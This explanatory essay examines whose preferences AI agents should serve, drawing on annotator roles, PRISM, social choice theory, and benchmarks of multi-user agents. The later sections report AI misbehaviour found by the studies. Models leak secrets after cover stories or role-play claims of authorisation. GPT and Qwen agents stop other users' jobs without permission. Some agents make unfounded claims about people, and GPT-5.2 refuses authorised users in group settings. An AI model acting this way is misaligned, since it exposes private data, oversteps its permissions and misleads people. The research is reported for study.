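Most of these mechanisms assume that people care about what the agent eventually does. That is doubtful for paid annotators, who may never use the agent. They have more reason to work quickly and give the answers they think the developer wants, especially if the developer screens them for agreement with its researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

The mechanisms also assume that annotators are supposed to report their own preferences. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers sometimes want annotators to instead extend the designers' preferences to new cases. An annotator who does this well isn't lying, but their answers don't reveal their own preferences.

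Payments are easier to arrange for annotators than for users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that reward people for reporting their opinions truthfully, even when nobody can check the answers. A simple version pays annotators when they agree with one another, but this could encourage people to hide unusual tastes.

Ordinary users care about the agent's behaviour, but most don't know how it combines feedback, and one vote among millions rarely matters. Misreporting is a greater risk when few people give feedback or when an organised group takes part. Users can also open several accounts. Medians, majority votes and random selection all count accounts, so a rule that prevents manipulation when each person has one account may fail when someone has twenty.

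The incentive to lie mostly disappears if a user's feedback affects only their own agent, because exaggerating would give them answers they like less. This is another advantage of personalised chatbots over shared ones. Housemates who share a robot don't have this option, and they often know enough about one another's wishes to work out which lie would help.

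## Deciding whose preferences count

Every method in the earlier sections starts from a list of people. A developer can learn what each person on the list wants, protect their privacy, combine their rewards and discourage lying, but these methods don't determine who belongs on it. Someone has to decide that, and the same algorithm can produce a different agent if the list changes.

### Four groups and one kitchen

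At least four groups have some claim to be counted: annotators, users, nonusers whom the agent affects, and the developer, which has its own interests and may have to answer for harm the agent does.

Suppose the developer of the household robot pays annotators to rate silent videos of it cleaning. The family downstairs has a baby who sleeps in the evening and again at noon, so the family scores vacuuming at either time at −3 and sweeping at 0. The developer mainly wants the robot to work while nobody is at home to trip over it. Ana, Ben and Chloe score the three options as they did when the robot had to combine their rewards. The table gives the average reward in each group, counting the family as one person:

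| Whose rewards count | Vacuum now | Sweep now | Wait until noon | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 5 | 3 | 2 | Vacuum |
| The three residents | 3 | 2.5 | 3.33 | Wait |
| The residents and the family downstairs | 1.5 | 1.88 | 1.75 | Sweep |
| The developer | 1 | 1 | 3 | Wait |

The robot knows every reward and always maximises the average, yet its choice depends on which row the developer picks. More feedback wouldn't help.

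*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account its effects on other people. The paper describes two ways social alignment can fail. The operator may break an existing norm, as Ana would if she ran the vacuum during the building's quiet hours. Or existing norms may not cover something that AI makes possible, such as a building full of robots that all start vacuuming at noon and wake the baby without breaking any rule.

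The same problem arises when a developer chooses a whole country as the population. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about special privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and other indigenous groups. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported them, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. A developer aligning a chatbot with either of these groups would have a clear majority to follow, which the near-even national split doesn't provide.

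### What happened when researchers changed the group

PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, lets researchers test how much it matters whose preferences count. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) drew groups of 10 to 100 people from a US sample of about 300 that roughly matched the census. For each group, they selected the chatbot its members rated highest on average, then checked how well that chatbot suited the whole sample and particular parts of it.

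Smaller groups were more likely to pick a chatbot that other people disliked. All-male groups made worse choices for the population than representative groups. However, groups of 100 white people seemed to make better choices for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, while leaving non-white people worse off. A developer who checked only the average would have concluded that leaving out non-white people was an improvement.

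No group's choice of chatbot could have pleased everyone. When people saw the most popular chatbot's answer beside those of three other chatbots picked at random, they chose it 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred another answer more than half the time.

Rankings also varied by region. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this variation may be chance, because random groups of 100 people also disagreed about which model was best. Differences in topic can't explain all of it, since people preferred different answers even to nearly identical prompts, such as prompts about whether God exists.

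PRISM is broader than most feedback datasets, but it doesn't represent the world's population. Its participants were English-speaking online workers, disproportionately white, Western and educated, and about 40% of them came from the British and American samples. In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English (Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi), according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers.

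That project also shows why asking the right people isn't enough. A language model's answers to one prompt tend to be similar, so annotators may never see the kind of answer they want. Someone who thinks family duty should come first can't express this by choosing between four answers that all recommend independence. The researchers therefore sampled deliberately varied answers and found that this made diverse preferences easier to learn.

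### Three roles for annotators

Which annotators are suitable depends on what their judgements are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to review. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, which means their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees.

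| Role | Whom to select | What to do with disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Treat it as error | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Usually take the majority's answer | Is this dose of a medicine correct? |
| Evidence about a community | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Keep the shares | Is it offensive to quote these song lyrics? |
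| Authority | A random, representative group | Settle it by a fair procedure | Should the chatbot take sides on a political controversy? |

InstructGPT is an example of extension. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, because they wrote the instructions and answered the annotators' questions. On this view, it made sense to screen annotators for agreement with the researchers, and developers can overrule annotators they think are wrong.

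On factual questions, a majority vote can be more reliable than any one annotator, under conditions given by Condorcet's jury theorem. If annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of eleven is right 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, adding annotators makes the result worse, and a majority vote of eleven is right just 25% of the time. When a developer wants to know what a community thinks, a 70/30 split is the answer, and reporting only the majority's view loses that information.

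Authority is the most demanding role for annotators. One annotator has no right to decide for everyone else, but Coyne argues that a random and representative group can act as a "mini-legislature" if the developer agrees to be bound by it. One objection is that annotators work for the company and so can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies to supervise them, and a company could likewise set up a process and then not interfere with it. That seems possible in principle, but a company can end an arrangement it made voluntarily, whereas an agency is usually backed by law.

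One task can't combine extension and authority. Suppose 60% of the public wants a chatbot to refuse political questions, the developer agrees, and its screening test removes half of the people who disagree. The remaining annotators favour refusal by 75% to 25%. The developer could then claim a clear public mandate, even though its own test produced part of the majority. Coyne warns that a company can shift responsibility to the public in this way while keeping control.

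Coyne recommends splitting feedback into separate questions and choosing one of the three roles for each. Even "helpful" covers both correctness, which depends on evidence, and length, which is mostly a matter of taste. The recommendation doesn't settle how much weight each question should get when the answers conflict. Coyne replies that the weighting is another question to which the three roles apply. But someone must then choose the role for that question, and in practice it will be the developer.

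### Asking the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the proposals with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles that a language model applies when it judges answers in training. About half the ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself. A model trained on the public's version was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic didn't adopt the public's whole constitution for its products, but later added a principle on disability rights from the project.

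In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted possible changes to the spec and adopted some of them.

Coyne thinks the collective version of a constitution probably treats people's answers as a mix of authority and evidence, because people outside the company choose the principles. The companies seem to have treated the answers more as evidence. Both companies decided whom to ask, how to turn the answers into rules, and which rules to keep. The participants influenced the result but couldn't have overruled the company.

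### Serving each user's own preferences

One response to disagreement is to avoid combining preferences wherever possible. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for this from three premises:

1. People often want different answers for good reasons. An engineer fixing a program and a student learning to write one need different explanations.
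2. Any single reward function favours some people's values over others'.
3. Adapting to each user helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else's answers worse.

The conclusion is that models should learn individual preferences within fixed limits on safety and accuracy.

Gârbacea argues that even if shared models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people, those users don't know what they are missing, and high average satisfaction can hide that the models serve some people badly. Some preferences change with the situation, but others, such as a taste for short answers, are stable enough to learn. The cost of personalization is also becoming less of an obstacle, since one processor can now serve thousands of small personal adapters.

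How much users gain is less certain. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested the claim on the people whose preferences the models had learned. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned and talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. This is how often they preferred each version's first answer:

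| Version | Chosen |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, with a learned profile of each user | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM feedback together | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% |

After longer conversations, people rated the pooled version 4.3 points out of 100 above the original, and the personal profile added only about 1.5 points more. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a diverse group rather than from using individual profiles. The pooled version may also have adapted to users indirectly, because their questions partly reveal what they want. The written descriptions did badly partly because they led to shorter answers.

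The study supports Gârbacea on stability. When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But the study also shows a danger in giving people what they choose, because what pleases someone in a short conversation may not be good for them over several years. Both versions trained on PRISM flattered users more and acted more like a friend, and people rated answers with these traits higher.

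The third premise is the weakest. It holds for how long an explanation should be, but not for a robot that wakes the baby downstairs or a chatbot that helps one user deceive someone else. Gârbacea accepts this and says behaviour that affects others should follow the same rules for everyone.

### Shared limits on personalisation

Those rules need an author. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes three tiers, each of which must stay within the limits set by the one above:

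- The company that provides the model blocks content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence.
- That company, or another that builds a product on the model, may add restrictions and requirements of its own. It might require several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis.
- The user decides everything else.

The paper argues that users should control what mainly affects them, while people with wider responsibilities should control what can harm others. For example, a user may have a rude or sarcastic chatbot, but not a racist one. The paper also warns of harms that no single user causes. If every chatbot confirms its user's opinions, people may lose the common ground they need to disagree productively, even though each of them likes the answers.

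The paper suggests that a chatbot could express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, but people disagree about those limits. Someone who rejects those values would correctly see this as taking sides. A defender can reply that having no limits also takes a side, because it exposes other people to whatever users want. This reply shows that some limit is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which limit to choose.

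Another difficulty is concentration of power. If many products depend on one model, its provider's restrictions apply to all of their users. The paper acknowledges that this could be a threat as well as an opportunity. Gârbacea suggests setting these shared limits collectively, through open deliberation that people can challenge, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values.

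### Making a fair collective choice

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from the idea that, ideally, the preferences of everyone an AI system affects should be considered. These people will disagree, and ordinary training already combines their feedback, but in a way that is hard to see. The researchers therefore argue that developers should choose openly how to combine the feedback, using social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions. They expect this to be fairer, to catch mistakes that a narrow group would miss, and to make more people willing to accept the system.

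A developer can't ask everyone, so some people have to represent the rest. A lottery could select a citizens' assembly that resembles the population, people could elect representatives, or each person could delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them.

The developer can also predict what the missing people would say. This involves training a model to estimate a person's ratings from their characteristics, applying it to a simulated group that matches the affected population, and combining the results. Suppose 80% of annotators are under 40, but only half of the people affected are. If 70% of younger people and 20% of older people prefer answer A, then A has the support of 60% of annotators but only 45% of the affected population.

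The calculation depends on accurate predictions. Traits predicted people's judgements only weakly in PluriHarms, so a simulated older person could represent a real one poorly. The developer also still has to specify who the affected people are before matching the simulation to them.

Social choice theory doesn't pick a single fair rule either. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

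| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

With the same votes, C wins under the Borda count, A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, and B wins under ranked pairs, which resolves a cycle of majorities by ignoring the narrowest one. A developer who knew the votes could therefore choose the rule that produces the winner they want. The best protection against this is probably to commit to a rule before collecting the feedback.

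People in a permanent minority may still object to any single result. Conitzer and colleagues compare them to diners who are outvoted on a restaurant and would do better to eat elsewhere. Different groups could have separate AI systems, but this might divide people unnecessarily, and the systems could come into conflict. Separate systems also don't work for a government that needs one system for all its citizens.

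### Harsanyi's argument for adding up rewards

Some people think there is a principled way to choose the rule. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a collective decision must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how AI researchers use this theorem. Its premises are:

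- Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function U_i can represent them.
- The AI system's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- Everyone has the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is.
- If everyone prefers one option or gamble to another, so does the AI system.

It follows that the system's utility function has the form

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + w_nU_n(x)

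with weights that don't depend on the outcome x. Roughly speaking, the last premise makes the system's utility depend only on how well each person does, and the axioms make that dependence linear because everyone ranks gambles by their average utility.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. He reasoned that if you choose for a group without knowing which member you will be, have the same chance of being each person, and don't mind risk, you will pick the option with the highest average utility.

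Each premise can be challenged. The second rules out some ideas of fairness. Under max-min, tossing a coin between vacuuming and waiting was better than either option, but under the axioms, a coin toss can't be better than both of its options. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is fairer has a reason to reject the second premise for collective decisions, even if they accept it for one person's choices.

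A system that maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities can ignore a preference they all share if their beliefs differ. Suppose Ana and Ben bet one point of utility on whether it will rain, and each is 80% sure of winning. Both expect to gain 0.6 points, so both prefer to bet. But one person's gain is the other's loss, so with equal weights the sum is zero whatever the weather, and the system would be indifferent to the bet.

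Zhi-Xuan and colleagues focus on the first premise. People may have no settled preference between two careers, and their preferences change over time. Even if each person has a clear utility function, adding the functions with equal weights requires a common unit, as averaging the residents' rewards did.

The theorem also takes the n people as given. Leaving out the family downstairs is the same as giving them a weight of zero, and the premises allow this. Someone who accepts every premise has a reason to add up utilities, but still has to decide whose utilities to include.

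### Norms and roles instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They argue that preferences come from people's values and reasons, and can be uninformed, unsettled or harmful to others. They also point out that annotators apply a standard when they judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, and rarely say what they want for themselves. In their view, an AI system should therefore follow the standards that suit its role, and people who disagree about outcomes should negotiate those standards.

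For a personal assistant, this means acting as a good assistant would, by learning what its user wants, leaving hard choices to the user, and refusing to harm other people on the user's behalf. Preferences still matter, but as information about how to do the job well.

The approach changes who has a say. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that writes stories by copying living authors. Adding up their preferences would favour allowing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might instead have a veto, because they could reasonably reject a rule that lets others take their work. When judging harm, a developer might give more weight to the views of the people most likely to suffer it, who often know the most about it.

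People may disagree about norms as much as about outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, and that each group can have its own norms where the system has little effect on outsiders. They also argue that it should be easier to agree on a few rules than on a way to compare everyone's utility. For example, residents of a building can ban vacuuming in the evening and at noon without working out how Ana's clean floor compares in value to a baby's nap.

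The first reply is risky because someone has to predict what people would agree to, and a developer may predict whatever suits it. The second depends on who counts as an outsider. The third is more convincing, although agreement can reflect unequal power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many social norms are oppressive, and they want rules that nobody affected could reasonably reject, not just existing ones.

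*Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up this approach and says the standards for each role should come from fair deliberation among the people with a stake in them. It also asks how communities with different ideas of a good life can become real authors of the models that serve them. This would give more people a voice, but someone still has to decide who takes part. For example, if the residents negotiate the quiet hours without the family downstairs, the rule may protect Ben's sleep but not the baby's.

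## Serving several users at once

Even after a developer has decided whose preferences count, two users can ask the agent for incompatible things at once. For example, a chief executive might tell the company's assistant to stop work on a new model while an engineer tells it to continue and post updates. The assistant can't gather more preference comparisons and retrain before it answers. It has to work out who is asking, who has the right to decide, and what it may tell each of them.

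### One decision with several principals

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, give each user i a utility function U_i, an authority level p_i and a private context C_i, which holds what only that user has told the agent. The agent then chooses an action a to

maximise Σ_i w_i · U_i(a; C_i, p_i), subject to a ∈ F(C_share, Π)

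Here w_i is the weight of user i, C_share is the information that users share, and F is the set of actions that a written policy Π allows. Each user has their own goal, as in multi-principal assistance games, but users here also differ in rank and in what they know.

Under the policy, the agent may not serve a lower-ranked user at the expense of a higher-ranked one whose request conflicts, or reveal private information to unauthorised people. These limits take priority over maximising total utility, so the agent may not tell Ben about Ana's medical appointment even if doing so would raise total utility by 100 points.

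Chat models aren't built to serve several users at once. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual message format has one slot for "the user", so a developer who connects three people to one model has to write their names into the text of a single message.

### Three stress tests

In the protocol of Yang and colleagues, each user talks to the agent in a private session. The agent sees everyone's messages and the shared information, then decides what to do and what to make visible to others. Each user receives an update about their own request and any changes they are allowed to see. The researchers built three tests on this protocol and ran them on 26 models:

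- **Conflicting instructions.** Between two and ten colleagues of different rank send requests, and the model has to choose which to accept. A separate set of scenarios checks whether it carries out the right requests, using constraints a program can verify, such as a word limit.
- **Access control.** The model guards a confidential resource, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. Other people try to get in by pressing for an answer, claiming authorisation or playing a role.
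- **Meetings.** The model has to find a time that suits every required participant. In half of the 216 scenarios, people state their availability at the start. In the other half, the model has to ask.

The score for choosing requests is

F₁ = 2 × (valid requests accepted) / (requests accepted + valid requests)

A model that accepts five requests, including three of the four valid ones, scores 6/9, or 67%. The access test has one score for keeping information from unauthorised users and another for giving it to authorised ones, because a model that refuses everybody keeps every secret. The table shows seven of the 26 models, with all scores out of 100:

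| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
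| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the highest average. The best models rarely chose the wrong request, but even GLM-5.3 failed to arrange a valid meeting in a fifth of cases.

### How the models failed

Models seemed to carry out requests less well when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied 94.2% of constraints when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. But a control experiment on four older models suggests that conflict isn't always the cause. In the control, each model received only the highest-ranked user's request from the conflict scenarios. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and 6 for GPT-4o-mini, hardly changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a single user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on requests from the compatible scenarios and 66.5% on those from the conflict scenarios,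 so the conflicting requests were probably harder even on their own.

Models tended to leak secrets over time. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised user access to a vault, then, after being told a cover story, gave out the session ID while still insisting that access was prohibited. A developer who tests only the first reply would miss these later leaks.

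The other people in the conversation also changed how models treated each user. In group conversations, GPT-5.2 served authorised users 60% of the time and leaked nothing to attackers. With one person at a time, it served authorised users 99.5% of the time but leaked something to 32% of attackers. It seems to have applied one level of caution to everyone in a group conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on both measures with one person at a time.

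In the meeting test, some models settled on a time before they had heard from everyone. Llama 3 70B announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30 although one required participant had just ruled out that time because of maintenance work. Success also fell as groups grew. When a single organiser answered for everybody, using the same calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 points in the four models tested. Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. The organiser may also have been easier to deal with than several people bargaining for their favourite times.

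No simple remedy worked for every model. A verified list of names and ranks, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 6. The researchers recommend checking access outside the model, so that keeping a secret doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

A language model played the users in the access and meeting tests, and replacing it with a weaker one cut meeting success by 3 to 28 points. The absolute scores are therefore less informative than the comparisons, and newer models may do better. The tests also give the tested model a ranking or an access list and measure whether it can obey it. They don't cover what the model should do when two people of equal rank want different things and no policy settles the conflict.

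### One agent for everyone or one each

Each person in a group could have their own agent instead of sharing one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where users' requests compete for something limited. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request, with teams in which each agent serves one user. In some teams, the agents could message one another.

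The four settings were researchers sharing a budget for running AI jobs overnight, programmers sharing the machines that test code before a release, urgent patients competing for appointments at a fully booked clinic, and friends sharing a food order or a booking. The table shows results for two Claude models in the first three settings, with teams that could communicate. The first two rows give results as a share of the best achievable value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient got a new one.

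| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the researchers checked whether the final order respected it. The coordinator's orders did so about twice as often as the teams' orders.

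The causes differed between the two tasks. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. With shared orders, messages often arrived too late. A user's request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47–67%. In more than half of the Claude teams' episodes, agents also made unfounded claims about people.

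Better communication helped less than one might expect. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because the agents could already read shared patient notes. The effective remedies were specific to each setting:

- For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. When told to rank jobs by value, it raised teams of four and eight above the coordinator.
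- In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the teams to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, which is also above a coordinator without those instructions.
- For shared orders, a lead made almost no difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed episodes, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

The study shows that separate agents do worse by default, and that a designer who knows the cause can sometimes close the gap. Paliskara and colleagues caution that nobody may be able to appoint a lead in shared workspaces that arise on their own.

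The simulation leaves out some drawbacks of using a coordinator. The researchers based each job's value on how important its user said it was, so nobody gained by exaggerating. Real colleagues would have a reason to call everything urgent if one agent divided the budget. The study also didn't score confidentiality, although a coordinator reads everyone's requests. A high group score can also hide conduct that people would object to. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, and the episodes where they did usually scored higher.

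### What developers' rules settle

AI companies publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI announced the current version of its rules, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found this "chain of command" essentially unchanged. The model should also ask for clarification when necessary, and use what it knows about a person without revealing private information.

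Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out a similar order of trust. Claude should usually trust Anthropic most, then operators (the businesses and individuals who build on the model), and then users. Operators can't override some things that users are entitled to, so the hierarchy isn't strict. Claude treats people according to their role in the conversation, whoever they are.

Both companies rank roles, but two colleagues who share an assistant are both users, so neither ranking determines which of them should prevail. OpenAI lets users override some defaults, but that doesn't help if one user wants a default and the other doesn't. Asking for clarification helps when a request is unclear, but the colleagues' requests may be clear and still incompatible.

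The business that deploys the model, called the operator, can decide which users take priority. Under Anthropic's rules, an operator may give a user as much trust as it has itself, which would put that user above the others. It could also write its own rule, such as letting whoever owns a project decide its schedule. Whether such a rule is fair depends on the moral grounds for giving some people priority.

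Anthropic's rules also have Claude treat a person differently depending on whether it is acting for them. If Ana and Ben share Claude, it acts for both, but if it negotiates with Ben for Ana alone, it should be honest and considerate towards him without representing his interests.

### A shared calendar with a secret

Ines and Jonas own a small firm in equal shares and use one assistant, which manages both calendars. They need to meet this week. Jonas asks for Tuesday afternoon and Ines asks for Thursday morning. Ines has told the assistant in confidence that she has a hospital appointment on Tuesday afternoon, which Jonas can't see in her calendar. Their rewards, compared with not meeting at all, are:

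| | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | −6 | 1 | 4 |
| Jonas | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | −1 | 3 | 5 |

With equal weights, Thursday is best. Without the appointment, Ines would have given Tuesday a 3, and Tuesday would have won by 8 points to 5. The assistant therefore needs the secret to choose well, and its choice can give the secret away. Suppose Jonas thinks there is a 10% chance that Ines has a private commitment on Tuesday, and that without one the assistant would pick Tuesday 80% of the time. If it picks another day, he should raise that 10% to

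0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 36%

The assistant has four obvious options.

The assistant can ask Ines privately whether it may tell Jonas that she is busy on Tuesday. This is probably the best first step, because only she can release the information. It fails if she doesn't reply in time, or if "busy" is enough for Jonas to guess the rest. He may also ask why, and in the access tests models leaked more as conversations went on. The assistant can't invent an excuse either, at least under Anthropic's rules. Claude's constitution allows it to withhold information but says it should basically never lie.

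To compromise between Tuesday and Thursday, the assistant could toss a coin or choose Wednesday. The coin gives an average total of 2 and might force Ines to miss her appointment or explain herself. Wednesday gives a total of 3, although it is nobody's first choice. Taking turns over several weeks is fairer, but if this week is Jonas's turn, Ines faces the same problem.

A model could follow authority, but neither owner outranks the other, so it might defer to whoever has the grander title or sounds more certain. When Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to people with junior titles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 7 points, while three other models weren't affected. The firm could decide in advance that Jonas schedules meetings about money. He could then choose the day, possibly badly, but he still wouldn't be entitled to know why Ines objects.

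The assistant can **decline** to choose and leave the decision to Ines and Jonas, which lets Ines decide what to say. But if Tuesday is already in the calendar, doing nothing gives Jonas what he wants. And if the assistant declines only when someone has a secret, declining reveals that there is one.

The firm can reduce most of these risks before any conflict arises. If the assistant routinely shows both owners' private commitments as "busy", without giving a reason, Jonas learns very little from a blocked Tuesday.
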